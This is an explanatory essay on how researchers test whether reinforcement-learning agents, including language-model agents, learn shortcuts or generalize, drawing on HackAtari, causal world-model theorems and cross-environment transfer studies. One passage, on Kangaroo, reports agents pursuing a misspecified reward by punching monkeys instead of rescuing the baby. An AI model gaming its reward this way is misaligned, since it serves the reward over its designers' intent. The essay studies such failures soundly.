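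Researchers should also set the pass mark in advance, based on the scores they would expect from the shortcut and from the intended solution. Suppose the apple is equally likely to be in any of ten places, including the fridge. An agent that only checks the fridge will succeed about 10% of the time, and one that searches everywhere will succeed nearly every time, so a pass mark of 80% would separate them. Researchers need to estimate the shortcut's score because it can be surprisingly high, as it was for the program that only went right in CoinRun. Without a pass mark, a researcher could present a middling score as either a success or a failure.

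Finally, one held-out regime is rarely enough. Each regime breaks only some regularities, and an agent may pass by luck, for example if it habitually opens the fridge and then the cupboard where the apple now is. Several regimes also help catch faulty tests. If an agent passes in four regimes and fails in the fifth, the fifth may have broken another shortcut, or it may contain a task that no agent could solve.

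### Measuring how much carries over

A common measure is the generalization gap, the agent's training score minus its test score. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random can have a gap of zero because it does equally badly in training and testing. The gap also depends on which environment is easier, regardless of what the agent has learned. Comparing the agent with its base model helps with both problems.

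Let $b$ be the base model's score and $a$ the score after reinforcement learning, with subscripts for the training regime (in) and the held-out regime (out). The held-in gain, held-out gain, transfer ratio and difference in differences are

$$G_{\text{in}} = a_{\text{in}} - b_{\text{in}}, \qquad G_{\text{out}} = a_{\text{out}} - b_{\text{out}}, \qquad T = \frac{G_{\text{out}}}{G_{\text{in}}}, \qquad D = G_{\text{in}} - G_{\text{out}}$$

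If the held-out gain equals the held-in gain, $T$ is 1 and $D$ is 0. Rearranging the terms shows that $D$ is also the amount by which training widened the generalization gap:

$$D = (a_{\text{in}} - a_{\text{out}}) - (b_{\text{in}} - b_{\text{out}})$$

These measures can still be misleading when one regime leaves more room for improvement than another. In this invented example, an agent improves from 20% to 80% in training and then faces two held-out regimes.

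| Regime | Before | After | Gain | $T$ | $D$ | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20% | 80% | 60 | | | 75% |
| Held-out A | 20% | 50% | 30 | 0.50 | 30 | 37.5% |
| Held-out B | 80% | 95% | 15 | 0.25 | 45 | 75% |

Training removed three quarters of the failures in B, the same share as in the training regime, but only three eighths of those in A. The transfer ratio, which is twice as high for A as for B, and the difference in differences both indicate better transfer to A. They do so because the base model already solved 80% of the tasks in B, which limited the possible gain there to 20 percentage points.

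The share of failures removed isn't a perfect replacement, because the last few failures may be unusually hard or even impossible to fix. The transfer ratio is also sensitive to noise when the held-in gain is small. A gain of 2 points in training and 3 points elsewhere gives a ratio of 1.5, which may be due to chance. It is best to report all four scores so that readers can make whichever comparison they need.

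An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why the base model's history also matters. Training in ALFWorld raised the score there by 47.2 points. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the score rose from 12.5% to 14.0%, a transfer ratio of 0.03. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it fell from 34.4% to 15.2%, a ratio of −0.41. However, the base model had reached 34.4% after 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, so that environment was not new to it, and much of the fall may be forgetting. Such forgetting would be a real drawback of the training, but it is not evidence that the agent learned a shortcut in ALFWorld.

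### Pong with a lazy opponent

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle automatically follows the ball's height, so an agent can take a shortcut and estimate where the ball is by watching its opponent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues credit this discovery to a 2024 paper by Delfosse and colleagues. They note that maps of the pixels influencing an agent highlight the ball and both paddles. The shortcut is therefore easy to miss, because someone looking at such a map might conclude that the agent was playing properly.

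*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested for the shortcut by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball travelled towards the agent. The agent still had to return the ball, but the opponent's position no longer showed where the ball was. A game of Pong ends when one player has 21 points, and the scores below are the agent's points minus its opponent's. DQN, PPO and IMPALA are standard reinforcement-learning methods.

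| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, seeing masks that mark the objects | 19 | 12 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |

DQN and PPO went from winning easily to losing badly, but IMPALA barely changed. The PPO agent that saw object masks instead of the ordinary screen also held up fairly well, so the training method alone did not determine whether an agent failed. However, that agent had trained on 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the ordinary PPO agent, and the shorter training may have contributed to the difference. The human players were beginners who lost heavily in both versions, but unlike most of the agents, they did no worse against the lazy opponent.

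### Testing agents on easier games

The lazy opponent is part of HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. The researchers didn't have the games' source code, so they changed the games by altering the console's memory during play. Earlier tests had often made games harder, so an agent might have failed only because of the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues argue that an easier game removes this explanation. If people do at least as well in the new version and the agent does much worse, the agent must have learned the original game in the wrong way.

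In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in the easier version all the cars stand still. People's average score rose from 17.7 to 35.8 crossings in the easier version, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8. IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. Some agents also failed after changes that people might not notice. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

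To check that the modified games were easier, the researchers recruited people online and assigned each to one of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the modified version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, which had added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had an altered maze.

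The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of both the collection and the study. It reports both "more than 224" and "over 200" variants. The text says the agents were tested on 30 variants, but the results list 32, across 17 games. For the human study, the text mentions 134 people, while the appendix says 160 finished and 128 remained after exclusions. The figure of 128 also appears in the description of the experiment and is probably the number the researchers analysed. These differences are too small to affect the main finding.

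The researchers measured the change in each player's score after subtracting the score $R$ of random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

A change of −100% means the player did no better than random play in the new version. This correction for random play matters because some modifications change how many points are available. In one version of Asterix, random play scored about nine times as much as in the original. But the measure has the same weakness as the transfer ratio. Under this formula, people's 3-point gain in Pong is an improvement of about 55%, while IMPALA's 3-point loss is a decline of only 10%, because people began close to the random score of −20.6.

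IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents that learned from the screen did worse overall. One of the ten is apparently Bowling, where IMPALA scored below random play even in the original game, according to the paper's figures, so the decline there means little. The other nine declines are clear. In Boxing, for example, IMPALA's score fell from 94 to −3 when its character turned red.

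Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions generally coped better than agents that see the screen. This is partly because a change of colour hardly affects object-based agents. The best of them, SCoBots, use decision trees and lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. SCoBots and similar agents still lost a lot of their score after most changes to the gameplay.

### When an easier game is still unfamiliar

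A change that makes a game easier for people can still show an agent something it has never seen. In Freeway, every training episode had moving cars, so a road full of stationary ones may be as strange to the agent as a new game. Kirk and colleagues' warning about unseen values applies here. In Boxing, turning the character red made the game no harder and did not change the right moves, yet IMPALA's performance fell to about the level of random play. This shows that unfamiliarity alone can make an agent fail.

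Novelty may still explain the difference, even though people had not seen stationary cars in Freeway either, because people already know what cars are. They also always played the modified version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of their improvement may come from experience. They could keep learning during the 15 minutes they spent on it, while the agents could not. An example screen from the study also includes advance notice that all the cars have stopped. The study is good evidence that most of the modified games were playable, but weaker evidence about why the agents failed.

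Some modifications also remove a source of points that the agents had learned to use. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her baby and gets points for punching monkeys along the way. With the monkeys gone, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Blüml and colleagues cite the agents' preference for fighting over rescuing the baby as a sign of misalignment. But the training reward gave points for punching monkeys, so the agent may have been following a reward that didn't match the designers' intentions, which is a different problem from relying on a cue.

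Despite these objections, many of the agents had learned rules that covered much less of the game than one would expect from their scores. Showing that they had learned a particular shortcut requires separate evidence, which is strongest in Pong, where the researchers named the cue and changed little besides the opponent's movement. Even there, a sharp fall in score does not prove that the agent was following its opponent. The score could also have fallen because a paddle frozen far from the ball is rare in ordinary play.

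Two further tests would help to settle this. The first places the opponent's paddle at various heights while keeping the ball on the same path. If the agent keeps moving to the opponent's height and missing the ball, it is following the opponent. Erratic movement would instead suggest that the unfamiliar image has disrupted its play. The second test changes the colour of the opponent's paddle but lets the paddle follow the ball as usual. An agent that plays well with the new colour but fails against the frozen paddle is probably relying on the opponent's movement.

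## What success or failure in a new environment proves

Suppose the household agent trained only in kitchens with the apple in the fridge, and researchers then test it in kitchens with the apple in a cupboard. If its score collapses, the obvious conclusion is that it learned a habit of going to the fridge. If its score holds up, the obvious conclusion is that it learned to search. Both conclusions rest on four premises:

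1. Either the shortcut or the intended solution could have earned the reward in training.
2. In the new regime, only the intended solution earns it.
3. The agent can otherwise operate in the new regime.
4. The agent did not already know the answers there.

### When a premise is false

The test is worth running only if an agent could have scored well in training either by searching for the apple or by going straight to the fridge. If a third of the training apples had been outside the fridge, an agent that scored 95% could not have relied on the fridge alone, and testing it in a second kitchen to establish this would be unnecessary. If the turn limit had been too short for a search, the agent could only have learned to go to the fridge. Some agents learn neither rule. They may memorize routes, learn to search badly, or gain almost nothing from training. In the last case, their scores elsewhere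 mostly reflect the base model's abilities.

The second premise is that the shortcut no longer works in the new environment but the intended solution still does. If the shortcut still works, an agent that relies on it will pass. The intended solution needs enough turns for a careful search.

The third premise is false if, for example, the new simulator expects "look inside fridge" where the old one accepted "open fridge". An agent that knows how to search will then fail because it lacks interface competence, one of several confounds researchers have to measure separately. The fourth premise is false if the test is contaminated, for example because the language model has read a list of where everything is in the new kitchens. Earlier reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. The base model Liu and colleagues used, for instance, had already been trained in WebShop.

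Unfamiliar commands can explain only why a good agent failed, and leaked answers can explain only a success. Success is also less likely than failure to happen by accident, because putting an apple on a table takes a series of correct commands and one persistent mistake is enough to prevent it.

If an agent succeeds in a sound test, that is good evidence that it doesn't rely on the shortcut the test disrupts, though it may rely on others. Failure is weaker evidence that it does rely on the shortcut, unless its behaviour also fits that shortcut. For example, an agent that opens the same empty fridge until its turns run out gives much stronger evidence of a shortcut than one that types commands the simulator rejects.

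### How far a result should change the odds

Probabilities make this more precise. In an invented example, researchers think a shortcut ($S$) and sound reasoning ($R$) are equally likely before the test. They expect a large drop in score 90% of the time if the agent learned the shortcut, and 40% of the time if it reasons soundly, because even a sound agent may struggle somewhere new. If the score drops, Bayes' rule gives

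$$P(S \mid \text{drop}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent relies on a shortcut, and that its performance in a new environment has a 90% chance of dropping if it does and a 40% chance if it is sound. A drop then raises the probability of a shortcut to only 69%. If the researchers match the commands, confirm that the tasks are solvable and let the agent practise with the harness, and these controls reduce a sound agent's chance of a drop to 10%, the same drop would raise the probability of a shortcut to 90%.

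The table adds three cases in which a premise is false. In one, half of the agents that would otherwise pass the test fail it because the commands are unfamiliar. In another, half of the agents that would otherwise fail the test pass it because answers have leaked.

| Test | Chance of a drop with shortcut | Chance of a drop with sound reasoning | Probability of shortcut after a drop | Probability of shortcut after no drop |
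|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| With controls | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar commands | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Leaked answers | 45% | 20% | 69% | 41% |
| Shortcut still pays | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Unfamiliar commands make a drop in performance weaker evidence that an agent relies on a shortcut, but they don't change the evidence from a success. Leaked answers make a success less informative and leave the evidence from a drop unchanged. If the shortcut still works in the new environment, an agent that uses it is no more likely to fail than a sound one, so neither result changes the odds that the agent relies on it.

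The initial probability of a shortcut also matters. If researchers initially put it at 10%, a drop in the original test would raise it to 20%, and a drop in the controlled test would raise it to 50%. Drops in two separate regimes would raise a 50% chance to about 84%, but only if the results are independent. If both regimes use the same unfamiliar harness, the second drop adds little evidence.

Researchers can't know these percentages exactly, but they can estimate them. For one, they can run a simple program that follows the shortcut and measure how badly it does in the new regime. For the other, they could train several agents with the apple in random places, so that the fridge habit gives no advantage, and count how many still do badly in the new kitchens. Without a comparison like this, the 40% is a guess, and the strength of the conclusion depends heavily on it.

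### What success across many environments implies

Passing any of the tests described so far rules out only one shortcut, but success across a large enough set of environments provably implies much more. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an environment as a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which, and a probability for each value of a variable given its causes. A change of environment is an intervention on this network, such as fixing a variable at one value or adding the same amount to every reading. The agent's regret in an environment is the difference between its expected reward and that of the best possible policy there.

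The theorems need several assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. Diagnosing a patient fits this description, but walking through a maze does not.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so no fixed rule is best after every change.
- The agent does well after every local intervention on every variable, where "local" means that the change to a variable does not depend on the others. It must also do well after every mixture, in which one intervention happens with some probability and another happens otherwise.
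- The agent knows which change has occurred. Coping with unannounced changes is at least as hard, so the conclusion applies to agents that can do that too.

Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, an agent with zero regret must have learned the causal network behind its reward, in the sense that someone who knew only how the agent would act after each change could work out all of the network's arrows and probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered network is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links.

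The proof uses the points where the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose a doctor must decide whether to isolate patients, and isolating a healthy patient is as bad as failing to isolate an infected one. The best policy is to isolate whenever the chance of infection is above 50%. We tell the doctor that an outbreak has infected each patient with probability $q$ and otherwise changed nothing. If the usual infection rate is $p$, the chance of infection is now $q + (1-q)p$. A doctor who starts isolating patients when $q$ passes 37.5% is acting on a usual infection rate of 20%, since $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. The proof applies the same method to changes in all the variables, which reveals how they influence one another and how common each value is.

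Richens and Everitt also give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients to learn what works there. To keep making good decisions whatever the treatment does, the doctor must know how the relevant diseases, symptoms and side effects are connected.

### Agents that pursue many goals

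A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covers agents whose actions do change their environment, which makes it more relevant to games and software. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal can have several parts to complete in order, and the number of parts is its depth. Suppose an agent achieves every goal of depth up to $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability of success. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and the error is at most

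$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the possible error is 0.37 at depth 5, about 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. Success therefore implies very little about how well an agent can predict its environment unless the tasks are long.

The proof again uses choices between two options. For example, a stiff fridge door might open on 70% of attempts. The agent can aim either for at most $k$ openings in ten attempts or for more than $k$. A good agent should aim for more than 6 openings when $k$ is 6, but for at most 7 when $k$ is 7. An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens roughly 70% of the time, even if the agent never states a probability.

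Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action don't need to know the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may have a policy that reveals nothing about them. For agents that pursue longer-term goals, the theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and does not act randomly. It shows that the policy contains a model of the environment, but the agent need not use that model to plan.

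Failure in a new environment does not prove that an agent lacks an accurate model of its environment. The agent could have an accurate model and still fail because it plans badly.

### Why a few test environments are not enough

These results assume far more successes than any ordinary evaluation can check. Richens and colleagues tried their method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which gives $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ transition probabilities. Testing each one with about 50 goals of depth 50 would take around 100,000 goals. The theorem as stated assumes success on every possible goal up to the given depth, though the proof uses only a small subset. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the full set grows doubly exponentially with depth. His version extends the result to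 agents that act randomly or see only part of the environment, and requires only a set of goals that grows singly exponentially, which is still far more than four or five held-out regimes.

Perfect consistency may not be necessary. In Richens and colleagues' experiment, every agent failed completely on some goals, yet the researchers could still recover an accurate model when average regret was low. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar results for average regret, including for agents that act randomly or have only partial information.

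But averages hide rare cases. Suppose an agent's memory fails to separate two situations that call for opposite predictions because an event has at least a 75% chance in one and at most a 25% chance in the other. If this failure affects 3% of the comparisons in a test, Nayebi's bound guarantees a loss of only 1% of the achievable score.

Nayebi concludes that "necessity is task-relative", meaning that to succeed, an agent needs to make only the distinctions its tests depend on. Finding an apple in a different cupboard in each of ten kitchens may show that an agent can search for apples, but it doesn't require the agent to predict what happens when the fridge loses power.

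It also matters whether the new tests change the goal or the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a room's heater and its warning light always come on together. An agent that knows this can plan for any goal involving the two, even if it doesn't know which one controls the other. If someone disconnects the light, however, the agent will need to know. Testing it on new goals in its training environment would not reveal that it lacks this knowledge.

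### Two models that fit the same training data

Even a perfect understanding of the training environment may not determine what an agent does elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment works and how the results relate to blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who are also taking another drug that keeps their blood pressure at the better level. Working through the paper's equations gives the following chances of a good outcome.

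| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the AI could have observed in training, but they lead to opposite treatments for patients on the second drug. An AI with the wrong model would do badly with these patients even though it relied on no obvious cue and made no mistakes in training. An outside observer could mistake this failure for the result of a shortcut.

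Data from more environments can narrow the possibilities, but the type of change also matters. If the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not what, an observer cannot use its earlier behaviour to rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI chooses the best treatment according to its own model. Real agents also make errors, so predictions about them would be even less certain.

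### Equal scores and different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an ordinary test but differ in ways the test does not measure. Forecasting an epidemic is a simple example. Early on, cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ days grows at the same rate as one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ days, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 5% at the peak of the second.

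The researchers found similar ambiguity in much larger systems. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated pictures.

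Reliance on a shortcut can vary with the seed too. D'Amour and colleagues trained language models to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings, then checked whether the models treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many professions and compared the results with the share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across seeds, even though the models did about equally well on the main task.

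D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failure, in which the rule that best fits the training data works badly in real use. For instance, some skin-cancer classifiers relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks contained information that the rest of the picture did not, any model that made the best possible predictions on the training data would have used them. Copies trained with different seeds should then fail in much the same way. Large differences between copies suggest that more than one rule fit the training data equally well. Agreement is harder to interpret, since training may produce the easier of two equally good rules every time.

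Small test sets can also make copies look different by chance. In a study of ten eye-disease detectors, D'Amour and colleagues had only 287 images from a camera type left out of training, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test. Their statistical check found that the small sample alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation with the new camera.

None of these systems learned by reinforcement, but the same lesson applies to agents. A test of one trained agent is evidence about that agent, and learning about the training method requires several runs with different seeds. For language-model agents, even several runs may miss an important source of variation, because they usually all start from the same base model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared public language models whose original training differed only in the seed. After the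 same further training on facts about invented people and places, the models had to combine pairs of facts that they had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 54% among models with 410 million parameters. The study did not use reinforcement learning either, but it shows that a result may depend on chance events long before the training under study began.

### Failing without a shortcut

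An agent can also fail in a new environment because it never learned how to act when it is unsure. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map earns the most reward. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

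The map shows where the otters are, so following it is not a shortcut. The robot hasn't seen enough maps to read new ones reliably, and training never gave it a reason to check. The first premise therefore leaves out an important case, in which an agent learns a legitimate way to do its task, carries it out perfectly in training and still fails elsewhere.

Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a hidden form of partial observability. Limited training data $\mathcal{D}$ leave many environments $\mathcal{M}$ possible, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in. If $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in environment $\mathcal{M}$, its expected reward in testing is the average over those possibilities:

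$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. The best policy may include actions that are not optimal in any single environment. Looking through windows is one such action, since a robot that knew which zoo it was in would go straight to the otters.

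In one experiment, agents had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until they were right, losing a point for each mistake. An agent trained with DQN learned to give the same answer every time it saw a given picture. This worked in training, where its first guess was right, but on new pictures it repeated its wrong guesses. A version that tried its next most likely answer after each mistake had the same training score and did better on new pictures. The two agents were equally good at recognizing clothes, so the difference came entirely from what they did after a wrong guess.

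The researchers then tried to train agents that allow for uncertainty. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on different samples of the training levels, penalizes disagreement between them, and keeps an action available if any of the four favours it. They tested it on four games in which earlier agents had done much worse on new levels. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of its initial random policy.

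This suggests that overconfidence causes part of the drop in performance on new levels. Another possible explanation is that policies trained on different levels pick up different cues, and combining the policies weakens the influence of each cue. Planting a known cue in some levels would help separate these explanations. If the method only teaches caution, the agent's response to the cue should stay mostly unchanged on levels where it is confident.

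### One ability or many

The test of the household agent began with two possible explanations of its behavior, a habit and sound reasoning. Treating sound reasoning as a single ability simplifies the Bayesian example, but an agent may instead have learned several rules that each work in a different range of environments. For example, keeping track of where it has looked would help in almost any search, opening containers before looking inside them helps in most buildings, and knowing the exact wording of a command helps only in one simulator.

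Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with an accurate causal model of its environment has all the information it needs to pursue any objective there. One body of knowledge can therefore support many skills, which is some reason to think a single ability underlies them. But this knowledge covers only one environment. A causal model of a kitchen, for example, contains nothing about how a web shop ranks its products. A general method for building and using such models might carry over to new environments, but these theorems do not show that an agent has learned one.

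Training on what seems to be a single skill can also produce narrow gains. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on stories that test their ability to work out what each character believes. The models became much better at the kinds of story they trained on. On OpenToM, a held-out set, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, depending on the training stories, while the base model scored 59.2%. One model's accuracy on another unfamiliar set fell from 27% to 14.5%. A person who became much better at one kind of story would probably improve at the others, but these models did not. They may have learned rules that suited one style of story, or each set may require another skill that the training did not provide.

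If an agent needs several skills at once, its overall score can fall sharply even when each skill carries over well. Suppose a task requires five skills, and each has an independent 90% chance of working in the new regime. All five will work only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. The agent would therefore fail about 41% of the time without relying on any shortcut, almost exactly the failure rate of a sound agent in the Bayesian example. Testing the skills separately would help find the cause, since the overall score doesn't show whether one skill is missing or all five are slightly weak.

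## Experiments that move language-model agents to new environments

A language model has many abilities before reinforcement learning begins. Training it in one environment can teach it skills that carry over to others, but it can also make the model lose some of the ability it already had. A test score measures only the net effect, and researchers have found effects ranging from useful gains to large losses.

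### The 2025 debate about imitation

The recent experiments followed a debate over whether reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued that it does in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model with 11 billion parameters on a card game and a navigation task, then changed one rule in each. In the card game, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the new values. In the navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to turns such as "left" and "slightly right".

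| Task under the new rule | Starting score | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown in pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of correct steps. Imitation removed nearly all of the model's ability to navigate with the new commands, probably because the model had learned to produce compass directions regardless of the prompt. Reinforcement learning did not cause this loss, but it added only about 3 points in the card game. It also needed a short supervised stage first to make the model answer in a stable format.

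These tests keep the task but change one rule. Liu and colleagues point out that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from similarly close variations rather than from very different domains.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks that differed more from their training. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, one using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and the other by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. They then tested both copies on twelve benchmarks. Each figure below averages four benchmarks.

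| Benchmarks | Starting score | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved other kinds of reasoning, but imitation badly damaged performance on non-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word choices less than imitation did. This makes sense because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts instead of someone else's text. A model that changes less should also forget less of what it could already do.

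That explains why the model kept its old abilities, but not why it gained new ones. About two thirds of its improvement in other reasoning came from a single planning benchmark, where its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitating copy scored higher there, at 68.6. The starting model had not had the usual training to follow instructions, so both copies may have improved partly by learning how to answer such questions.

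*Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports a less favourable result. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy had risen by 1.74 points on mathematics and fallen by 0.31 points in other domains. The gap widened with more training, then levelled off after about one pass through the data.

The two findings are compatible because reinforcement learning can preserve a model's abilities much better than imitation and still add little outside its training domain. The advantage over imitation may not last. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes it to differences in training data and proposes to narrow it by filtering the examples that the model imitates.

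### Five environments tested against one another

Most of this debate concerned models that answer single questions. Xi and colleagues extended it to agents that act over many turns. They used GRPO to train models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, then tested each agent in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, BabyAI, TextCraft (the item-crafting game) and SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine. The table shows how many points the 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost, with gains in the training environment in bold.

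| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

On average, this model gained 41.5 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in other environments, a transfer ratio of about 0.08. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively, so the narrow gains from its ALFWorld training were fairly typical.

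Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. It had learned a lot that was useful throughout WebShop, but most of this did not help in the other environments.

The test environment mattered as much as the training environment. Training in almost any environment helped in BabyAI and TextCraft, which require little background knowledge, but rarely helped much in ALFWorld or SearchQA. Xi and colleagues suggest that these two are difficult because they accept only exact actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command. A poor score in ALFWorld may therefore reflect how hard it is for an agent that has not trained in it, rather than a shortcut the agent learned elsewhere.

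The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, and the agents' behaviour helps explain it. The untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and had trouble finding the important details in the results. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked the right product. This change in behaviour is more convincing evidence of transfer than the score alone, because both environments clearly require the skill. But the same training lowered the agent's ALFWorld score by 9.8 points, so calling the agent simply general or narrow makes little sense.

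Other failures differed between familiar and unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' errors into eight types. In WebShop, losing track of earlier information accounted for 4.3% of errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of errors by agents trained elsewhere. Overconfidence, in which an agent stuck to its first idea without checking it, made up more than 10% of errors in every environment.

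The narrow gains are unlikely to be caused by a small model having room for only one set of skills. An agent that had already trained in WebShop went on to reach 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. These agents were tested only in environments they had trained in, so their high scores are not evidence that they could handle a sixth.

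The order of training affected performance in environments the agent had not trained in. An agent that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10.0 points higher in ALFWorld than one that trained in the opposite order. Xi and colleagues think that moving from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one works as a course of increasing difficulty.

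### Did lists of valid actions cause the BabyAI failure?

The largest drop was in WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that gives the agent a list of valid actions at every turn. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list and could not choose valid actions properly without it. If so, it had learned a shortcut, since picking from a list earns reward in BabyAI but does not work in environments without one. They support this conclusion with an analysis of the agent's behaviour and an example, but not with a comparison to an agent trained without the list.

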